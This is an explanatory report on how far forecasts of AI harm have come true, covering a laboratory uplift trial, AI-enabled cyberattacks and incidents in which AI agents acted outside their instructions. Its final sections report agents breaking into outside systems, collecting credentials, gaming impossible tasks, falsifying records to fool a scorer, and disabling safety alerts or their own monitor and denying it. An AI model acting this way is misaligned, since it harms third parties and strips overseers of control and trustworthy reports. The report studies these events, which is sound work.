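There were some signs that AI helped with parts of the work. Growing cells was one of the core tasks, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the internet group.

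Because so few people finished, the researchers then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

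The AI group became less convinced over time that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers in one of the harder tasks, and beginners may have struggled to spot the mistakes.

Before they knew the results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, with medians of 30% and 40%. Experts, who had earlier underestimated how soon AI would pass a virology test, overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. AI's skill at answering questions evidently carried over to practical work less than they had assumed.

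When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What the trial can't show

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

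The study also doesn't show what later models can do, because it ended in August 2025 and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the study with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7%.

The tasks also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project, so the trial was easier than a real attempt. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and better tools, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

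The trial is least informative about trained people, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. CSIS describes research, published in August 2026, in which experts used specialised AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. This took expert knowledge and extensive laboratory work, so it is weak evidence about novices, but it shows that AI can help experts with difficult biology.

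AI companies test for this kind of help before they release a model. They set capability thresholds in advance, and a model that crosses one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. But it also wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. So a model can be dangerous even if it is below a company's threshold. Anthropic set the threshold and made the judgement itself, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

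### Which forecasts have failed?

The election record counts against the prediction that deepfakes would cause widespread, obvious disruption. Elections in dozens of countries tested that prediction fairly in 2024, and American campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements in 2026 without any sign of such disruption. The record is much weaker evidence against small effects in close races, growing distrust of genuine evidence or persuasion by chatbots, because hardly anyone has measured these in a real election.

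It is too early to judge the forecasts of an epidemic in 2028, and even that year may not settle much, because if the true risk is 1.5%, an epidemic is very unlikely to happen anyway. Only a smaller biological forecast has clearly failed, that AI in mid-2025 would more than double novices' success in the laboratory. The trial result also counts against the earliest version of Amodei's warning, at least for novices, since the trial took place about two years after he gave it. It can't show whether he was right by July 2026, when the models were considerably better.

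## How much of the predicted AI-enabled cyberattack has appeared?

In 2025 Malcolm Murray, who builds risk models at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, asked where all the AI-enabled cybercrime was. By late 2026 criminals and states were using AI in real attacks, and the best models had become much better at hacking in tests. But most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses, and no independent measure of damage shows a jump that AI clearly caused.

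### What Murray's experts expected

Murray's own research gave little reason to expect a flood of attacks in 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) considers a scenario in which criminals break into one of America's largest listed companies. It divides the risk into six parts: the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each of three successive stages, and the damage from a successful attack. The experts estimated only the chance of success at the middle stage, in which a group that has already tricked its way in must create and install malware.

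Forecasters in an earlier study had put the chance of success at this stage at 25% without AI. The experts then looked at five problems from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. The five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they assumed it was the hardest problem an AI model could reliably solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. The estimate rose to 30–35% with models available at the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

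Expected damage is the product of all six parts. If one part rises from 25% to 30–35% and the other five stay the same, expected damage rises by 20–40%. If that part rises to 40–65% instead, expected damage rises by 60–160%. An increase of 20–40% would be easy to miss in records of cybercrime. The total effect could be larger, since AI might also help criminals make more attempts or succeed more often at the other stages.

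These estimates come from only five people, and some participants felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty nudged their answers upwards. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed sharply. For the second-hardest exercise, the three whose answers counted in one group gave 55–60%, and the two in the other gave 33%. The first group thought that many gangs have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second thought that hacking exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, unlike real attacks.

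One of the more worried experts gave a low estimate for the easiest exercise, partly because existing models could probably already solve it. The expert wrote that if that ability helped criminals much, there should perhaps be some real-world effects.

### Official forecasts and their outcomes

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. On the British government's scale, that phrase means a probability of at least 95%. The agency said AI would help attackers most with deceiving people, and that unskilled attackers would gain more from this help than skilled ones. It also thought AI was likely to contribute to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment.

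The two years ended in January 2026. The NCSC had said that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI, but its figures show no steady rise. It handled 371 incidents in 2023 and 430 in 2024, according to its *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, and its 2025 review gave 429. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The number of incidents it considered nationally significant fell from 204 to 80 between the last two reviews. The drop is so large that a change in classification may explain part of it.

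The forecast could still be right. The NCSC sees only the attacks that victims report, and most of those don't need its help. More importantly, the forecast was about what AI would add. Attacks could have fallen for some other reason and still be more numerous than they would have been without AI. This makes the forecast very hard to score, even though it came with a 95% probability.

The NCSC was more accurate about the kind of attack to expect. It predicted in 2024 that AI would improve existing methods, and repeated this a year later in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the NCSC's November 2026 review found that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four well-known routes. The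 NCSC was assessing its own forecast, and the result fits the advice it has given for years, so it had no obvious reason to look for new kinds of attack.

In May 2025 the NCSC also judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, because skilled attackers would still have to take part. Six months later the security company Trend Micro predicted that criminals would run entire campaigns without human intervention in 2026 (Knowles, 2025, *AI-powered cybercrime to become fully automated by 2026*). AI agents did break into real companies' systems that year, but the best-known cases came from the developers' own tests, with no criminal in charge (Stuff, 2026). The NCSC's review does not support Trend Micro's larger claim. An automated attack might go unrecognised, but Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks and should have to give an example of one.

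In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus estimated the chance of an attack before 2025 in which language models played an important part. Their final forecast was 0.4%, and the answer was no. The low figure required little foresight because the period was nearly over by then.

The newest forecasts run to 2028. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC expects that attackers will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by then. This forecast is much better than the one from 2024 because it names an event, but checking it will still require evidence that the malware was AI-powered.

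### From tests to real attacks

Reports about AI and hacking often mix up what a model can do, what attackers have tried and what damage they have caused. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* describes an example from August 2025, when the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware. The program turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. It was evidence of what a model can do, but no criminal had used it.

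That month Anthropic also disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude for "large-scale theft and extortion of personal data". This was real damage, although Anthropic's report can't establish how much of it the hackers would have done without Claude.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The campaign is evidence of attempted use and, for the organisations that lost data, of damage. It also fits the NCSC's view that skilled people would remain involved. Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's account, and the company stood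 to gain from it because it made Claude look powerful and the company's monitoring look effective.

The most dramatic evidence from 2026 comes from tests of capability. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. With cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an attack on a simulated software supplier's customers in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Nobody had asked Astra to carry out this attack, but it took place in simulation and harmed nobody.

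OpenAI had already named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at this level can, roughly, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The label is the company's judgement of capability, not a record of attacks. Such a model can presumably solve the hardest exercises that Murray's experts saw. Their estimate of 40–65% doesn't necessarily apply to today's criminals, though, because the experts assumed that attackers could use the model's full abilities, and OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

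The best public data on real attacks contain little information about AI. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about three quarters of them, according to Arab48's *أكثر من 200 هجوم سيبراني استهدف البنية التحتية البريطانية خلال عام* (2026). The count covers attacks of every kind. Britain and EU states say Russia's security service attacked Poland's energy grid in December 2025 and could have cut off power to 500,000 people. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused direct losses of more than $260 million. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press report, describes both attacks without attributing either to AI.

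There is better evidence that attackers are trying AI. Russian hackers have adapted openly available models for their intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Ordinary criminals seem to have found AI harder to use. Researchers at Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde analysed a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and found that most cybercriminals lacked the skills or resources to innovate with AI. It helped them most in avoiding detection and running social media bots for fraud and harassment, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*.

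Forum posts are a poor guide to states and well-organised gangs, which have no reason to discuss their work there. Even so, the finding is consistent with the view at a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, where participants considered attackers' adoption of AI incremental and not yet transformative (Mount, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*).

### What an 89% rise counts

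The most alarming growth figures come from companies that sell security. Williams and Scurrell report that CrowdStrike observed an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in one year. IBM estimates that AI-enabled attacks rose by more than 50% in 2026, according to Stuff.

In CrowdStrike's phrase, "AI-enabled" describes the attackers rather than their attacks. Suppose 1,000 groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and the number of groups that CrowdStrike knows to be using AI grows from 100 to 189. Attacks by AI-enabled adversaries would rise by 89%, from 1,000 to 1,890, but the total would stay at 10,000. If a gang started using a chatbot to translate its emails, all its attacks could be counted as attacks by an AI-enabled adversary.

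Counting attacks instead of attackers would help only if investigators could tell which attacks involved AI. They usually can't see the attacker's screen, so they rely on clues such as the style of a program, or on an AI company's report that it has banned somebody. A fluent email looks the same whether a chatbot or a good writer produced it. As with incident databases, the count can rise just because investigators get better at spotting the clues. It can also be too low, because skilled attackers can remove the clues.

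CrowdStrike and IBM both see many attacks, and their figures may well reflect a real increase in the use of AI. Such an increase would also be expected if attackers adopted AI at about the same rate as everyone else. Both companies profit when customers worry about attacks, and a percentage without the underlying number makes good advertising because it doesn't show the size of the increase. A 50% rise could be from 100 to 150 or from 100,000 to 150,000.

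IBM also puts the average cost of a data breach at almost $5 million, which has hardly changed from $4.88 million two years earlier, in 2024. This average doesn't measure how many breaches there were, but it gives no sign that breaches have become much more damaging.

### Would a real rise be visible?

AI could greatly increase the damage from cybercrime without the increase appearing in the statistics. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year, made up of roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added $100 billion a year, the total would rise by a fifth to about $600 billion, still well within that interval.

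Counts that use the same method every year are better at showing change, even if they miss most of the harm. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, while ransomware payments tracked by the analysis firm Chainalysis fell from $1.25 billion to about $814 million. Neither series can establish whether AI is causing a crime wave, because neither separates AI from other causes. Investment fraud accounts for much of the FBI's total, and police operations and victims' refusal to pay helped reduce ransom payments. Both comparisons also end before the most capable hacking models appeared.

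If AI helps attackers find software flaws, more attacks should exploit flaws that haven't been publicly disclosed. Williams and Scurrell cite CrowdStrike's finding that 42% of exploited flaws were in use before disclosure. That figure covers a single year, so it can't show a trend, and states found undisclosed flaws long before they had AI. The NCSC noted in May 2025 that the gap between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, well before Astra or the other models that now worry it most.

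### The case that the danger was overstated

John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer in 2025 that he favoured "the more cyber-chill takes". NotPetya, potentially the most expensive cyberattack in history, caused about $10 billion in damage, and other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Halstead also thought that breaking into the most important infrastructure required a long series of varied tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, and that an AI system able to do them alone would be "very close to AGI".

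An attacker with the necessary skill may still choose not to attack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war. It is unclear how giving them better AI would affect the risk.

This convincingly explains why 2024 and 2025 passed without a catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about frequent, moderate attacks. If AI helped criminals carry out 34 more attacks a year, each causing $300 million in damage, their combined damage would exceed NotPetya's without any single attack setting a record. Criminals are also harder to deter than states, because a government can't threaten a gang it hasn't identified.

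The argument about capability has become outdated fastest. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, warned in the same article that there was no past data on such systems, so people might "feel safer than we are". A year later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which Halstead wrote with Luca Righetti, examines a more worrying scenario, in which programs spread by themselves and destroy data, as NotPetya did. The main obstacle to making such a worm is finding a sufficiently powerful flaw in widely used software. Experts and forecasters thought the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 would roughly triple if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers overcome that obstacle.

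The forecast was conditional, so a year without such a worm doesn't refute it. The survey took place in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Models may have acquired the skill since then, but the condition also requires that many attackers can use it. Access restrictions therefore matter a great deal, and they become much less effective once anyone can download a similarly skilled model.

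### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

*Frontier AI's Impact* and the NCSC gave different answers to this question. According to the NCSC's account of the 2024 review, it said that year that AI would help defenders more than attackers.

A few months later, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) reviewed the literature, analyzed benchmarks and surveyed experts, and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that AI had affected attacks, especially those that deceive people, much more than defense, and had no measurable effect on how quickly defenders fixed flaws and installed the fixes. The experts expected attackers' advantage to shrink but not disappear.

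Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, thinks both sides will be right at different times. He told Transformer that attackers and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws, but once a defender fixes a flaw, nobody can exploit it again. He suggests that in ten years programmers' tools might find flaws automatically before software goes on sale, but he calls the interim "kind of scary".

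The interim is dangerous because an update protects only those who install it. If a firm takes 30 days to install updates and attackers need 20 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, the firm is vulnerable for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the firm is vulnerable for 28, even though the software's maker did everything right. AI helps this firm only if it also lets the firm install updates faster.

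In October 2026, AI helped researchers discover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on, according to Boston 25 News. Governments and companies rushed to install updates before anybody could use the flaws to take over web servers. The case fits both sides of Schneier's argument, because the discovery will make those websites safer but temporarily left the slowest to update in more danger.

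Large companies have the resources to move quickly. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that keep up and a large proportion that don't. Some of the slowest systems to change are in factories and power stations, where ITPro notes that older equipment may be difficult to update at all. Better tools for writing new software won't fix these machines, so Schneier's interim could last until their owners replace them.

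## Have AI agents begun to cause harm by acting outside their instructions?

Yes, but the documented damage is modest so far. In 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of several companies and an Australian government agency without permission. They copied private data and, in one case, deleted records. These events are relevant to a much older prediction that capable AI systems would do such things in pursuit of almost any goal.

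### The prediction

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program this behaviour. A system that was good enough at planning would arrive at it from the goal alone, because the robot can't win games while it is switched off and would win more of them with more computing power.

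The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some means, such as staying in operation and having more resources, help with so many goals that a wide range of intelligent systems would probably pursue them. Bostrom also warned that a system might satisfy the wording of its goal in a way its designers never intended, for example by paralysing people's faces into grins when told to make them smile.

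Together, these arguments make three claims about capable systems that pursue a goal:

- They exploit badly specified tasks, for example by getting a pass mark without doing the work.
- They seek resources and access beyond what they were given.
- They resist limits, including attempts to correct them or shut them down.

Neither writer gave a date, and both had in mind systems far more capable than those of their time. Years without such behaviour therefore didn't count against their prediction, and nobody can give it a Brier score.

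The claim that AI agents will seek resources even when their goals are harmless would gain support if an agent with such a goal took extra access because access is generally useful, especially if its training had never rewarded that. The claim would lose support if very capable agents often had the opportunity and a reason to take extra access but stopped and asked instead. If an operator wrongly tells an agent that a real company is part of an exercise, and the agent attacks it, the incident is little evidence either way, however much damage the agent does.

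### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a round of hacking tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

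The 1,200 agents include some that used the board on other days, so the 58% figure doesn't measure how many of the agents that could have joined the attack did. METR found that the vast majority of those using the board on the afternoon of 11 July had joined it. But most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board.

OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. In METR's later reading, the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes but, judging by their messages, assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check how the agents obtained the codes, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

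The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and used four accounts at other online services. At OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it had to divert staff to security work and delay some research, at what it called significant cost.

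METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR said the report noted any omissions that mattered to its conclusions. The broad scale of the attack is less doubtful than the motive, because OpenAI's own account also describes agents coordinating a large intrusion over several days.

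### Other break-ins and leaks

OpenAI and its competitors later made more disclosures. The table draws on Fortune (2026), Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* and the Hindustan Times.

| Developer | What the agents did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months | More than 15,000 edits, some of which moderators had to delete |
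| OpenAI | Broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics | Access to public and non-public files |
| OpenAI | Posted ChatGPT users' pictures on image-hosting sites | 53 cases |
| OpenAI | Used a developer's credentials to get US Census Bureau data | None known, as the data were public |
| OpenAI, apparently | Tried to hack a US Education Department website | None found |
| Anthropic | Entered an outside organisation's system | Read a user's personal information |
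| Anthropic | Attacked a real business whose name resembled that of a fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic | Compromised accounts unrelated to the test, then backed off | Unauthorised access |
| Anthropic | Uploaded a malicious software package to a public site | Real systems installed it |
| Google | Hacked outside companies | Three companies affected |

Meta also disclosed that its AI had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

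Most of these events are incidents under the OECD's definition, because the agents violated somebody's privacy or interfered with their property. The failed attempt on the Education Department and a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November are at most hazards. In the OpenAI case, one of the company's agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

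The affected organisations often didn't know what had happened. Two of the three in Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected the activity, according to PBS. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency. Anthropic found its first three cases only by searching 141,006 test runs in which its models had internet access. A developer that doesn't search its records will have fewer incidents to disclose, so the least careful company could look the safest when totals are compared.

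Disclosure dates are also a poor guide to when events happened. Anthropic's earliest case happened in April, but the company disclosed it at the end of July, after the news about Hugging Face had prompted a review. In September OpenAI published six reports on misbehaviour from the previous six months, together with a new voluntary policy for such disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

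### The British test on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off their developers' cybersecurity filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* describes these as ranging from hacking a website to tricking real people online. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that a second testing firm reported more cases on the same day, 4 August.

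The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. The share of runs with an unauthorised action may be lower than 16%, because one run can include several. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but this would show that one model is safer only if both had attempted similar tasks a similar number of times.

Some of the institute's instructions to the agents were wrong, and it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they happened. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task in the intended way, so impossible tasks can't explain those runs.

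### METR's catalogue

Most misbehaviour by agents is less dramatic than a break-in. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It rates each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope of its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). A case could rate high on one scale and low on the other, for example if an agent openly used a server without permission (overreach) or stayed within its task but lied about having finished it (deception).

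Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resisting shutdown or an active investigation.

By June 2026 the catalogue held 44 incidents. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

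The catalogue is a better guide to the kinds of misbehaviour that occur than to how common they are. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests, and its staff picked them as the most interesting after quickly reviewing more than 100 successful attempts to cheat. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes its examples more relevant to the prediction. However, METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

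### Tens of thousands of episodes

Mills (2026) reported a far larger figure in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

The total combines failed attempts with successful ones, and real use with tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from or tamper with its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but these were runs in which it couldn't solve the task any other way.

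Without a breakdown, nobody can tell how many of the episodes were incidents, hazards or neither. It is also unclear how reassuring the lack of known harm is, because several victims of the confirmed break-ins had noticed nothing.

Other counts are smaller because they have higher thresholds or different sources. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Loss of Control Observatory can't confirm Axios's figure or California's because its counts exclude experiments.

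### Early confirmation or faulty tests?

Some researchers see these events as the old prediction coming true. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, makes the claim in its title. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Others blame the people who ran the tests. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traced the incidents to preventable weaknesses in test environments and noted that the models were still trying to complete their assigned tests.

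The argument for human error is strongest for Anthropic. It had told its models that they had no internet access when, by mistake, they did, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers its first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make a model behave as intended. It also states that none of the models deliberately tried to escape, according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation fits the case of the business with the unlucky name well, because a person with the same false information might have made the same mistake.

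This explanation fits the Hugging Face attack less well. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI's set-up was still badly flawed. It had switched off safeguards its public products use, and the monitoring it used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This suggests the public product is much safer than the test version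 was, but it also shows that the underlying model had a tendency that needed suppressing.

**Exploiting badly specified tasks.** The two sides hardly disagree on this part of the prediction. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), and some were impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Including impossible tasks makes the test faulty, but they are also the sort of badly specified task that the prediction was about. OpenAI notes that the basic behaviour isn't new, citing an agent from about a decade ago that kept circling to collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. But an agent looking for a shortcut can now break into another company's systems.

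The evidence that agents seek resources is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This closely resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent also reported unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That doesn't count against the prediction, because agents could seek resources without being malicious.

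But OpenAI's training offers a simpler explanation. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed their surroundings and contacted one another without permission increasingly often. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the probing, and it thinks the unauthorised contact grew out of training agents to work in teams. A model rewarded for probing may keep doing it out of habit, without any plan to use the access to reach its goal.

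A developer could test these explanations by training a similar model without rewarding it for cheating, then giving it the same impossible tasks. If it still collected credentials, the habit explanation would look much weaker. METR has called for independent investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced misbehaviour, according to The Decoder. Evidence that they did would not be entirely reassuring, because OpenAI hadn't meant to reward cheating and only discovered the pattern afterwards.

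Hacking tests also don't explain every case. The evaluation lab Transluce found that OpenAI's agents were often answering ordinary research questions when they misused government websites. Some agents looked for weaknesses in the sites after normal methods failed. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* notes that most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed involved routine research, and that Transluce couldn't clearly attribute some of the other activity to OpenAI. These cases did little damage, but they are better evidence for the prediction than an attack by an agent that a company had told to hack.

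**Resisting limits** has the least support. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority when tasks were hard. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. During the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, but they did so on a small scale and to fool the scorer rather than to avoid being shut down.

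A few later events look closer to resistance. When moderators of the German wiki began deleting the agents' pages, one agent directed the others to a backup. On 20 September OpenAI's automatic "kill switch" failed to stop an agent that had made unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot, and engineers ended the training run two and a half hours later. Nothing in Tom's Hardware's account suggests that the agent caused the failure, so this was a broken safeguard rather than resistance, though that is also worrying.

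The most troubling cases happened in October during ordinary coding work at OpenAI. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. As of June, METR's catalogue had contained no effective attempt to disable monitoring. OpenAI is trying to determine whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, and says it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation".

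Tests may not settle that question. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported that models that often reason about how they are being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Many people had expected models to behave best when they recognised a test. If the finding holds for other models, tests could exaggerate how often agents exceed their instructions in real use. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the October cases, which happened during real work.

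## Why does harm lag behind what AI systems can do?

A capable AI system causes harm only if several other conditions are met. Somebody has to have access to it, that person has to want to do damage or the system has to malfunction, the attempt has to work, and the defences against it have to fail. If even one of these conditions is hard to meet, harm can stay rare while capability rises quickly. The hardest condition to meet depends on the kind of harm. Some of these obstacles could change within months, while others may last for decades.

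### Harm as a chain

Risk analysts often estimate the probability of harm by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a version with three terms: the probability that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. A fuller version has five parts: a capable system, someone with access, a motive or a malfunction, successful execution, and defences that fail.

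Making one link ten times more likely makes harm ten times more likely if the other links stay the same, but often they change too. In an invented example, a model can help people break into small firms' payroll systems, and at first only security professionals can use it. Then the developer gives access to ten times as many people, and the newcomers have no technical skills. Later, a new version guides beginners through every step.

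| | Professionals only | Ten times the access | Ten times the access, plus help for beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who try to steal with it | 1% (100) | 1% (1,000) | 1% (1,000) |
| Share of those who manage the attack | 20% (20) | 2.2% (22) | 20% (200) |
| Share of those attacks that get past defences | 5% (1) | 5% (1.1) | 5% (10) |

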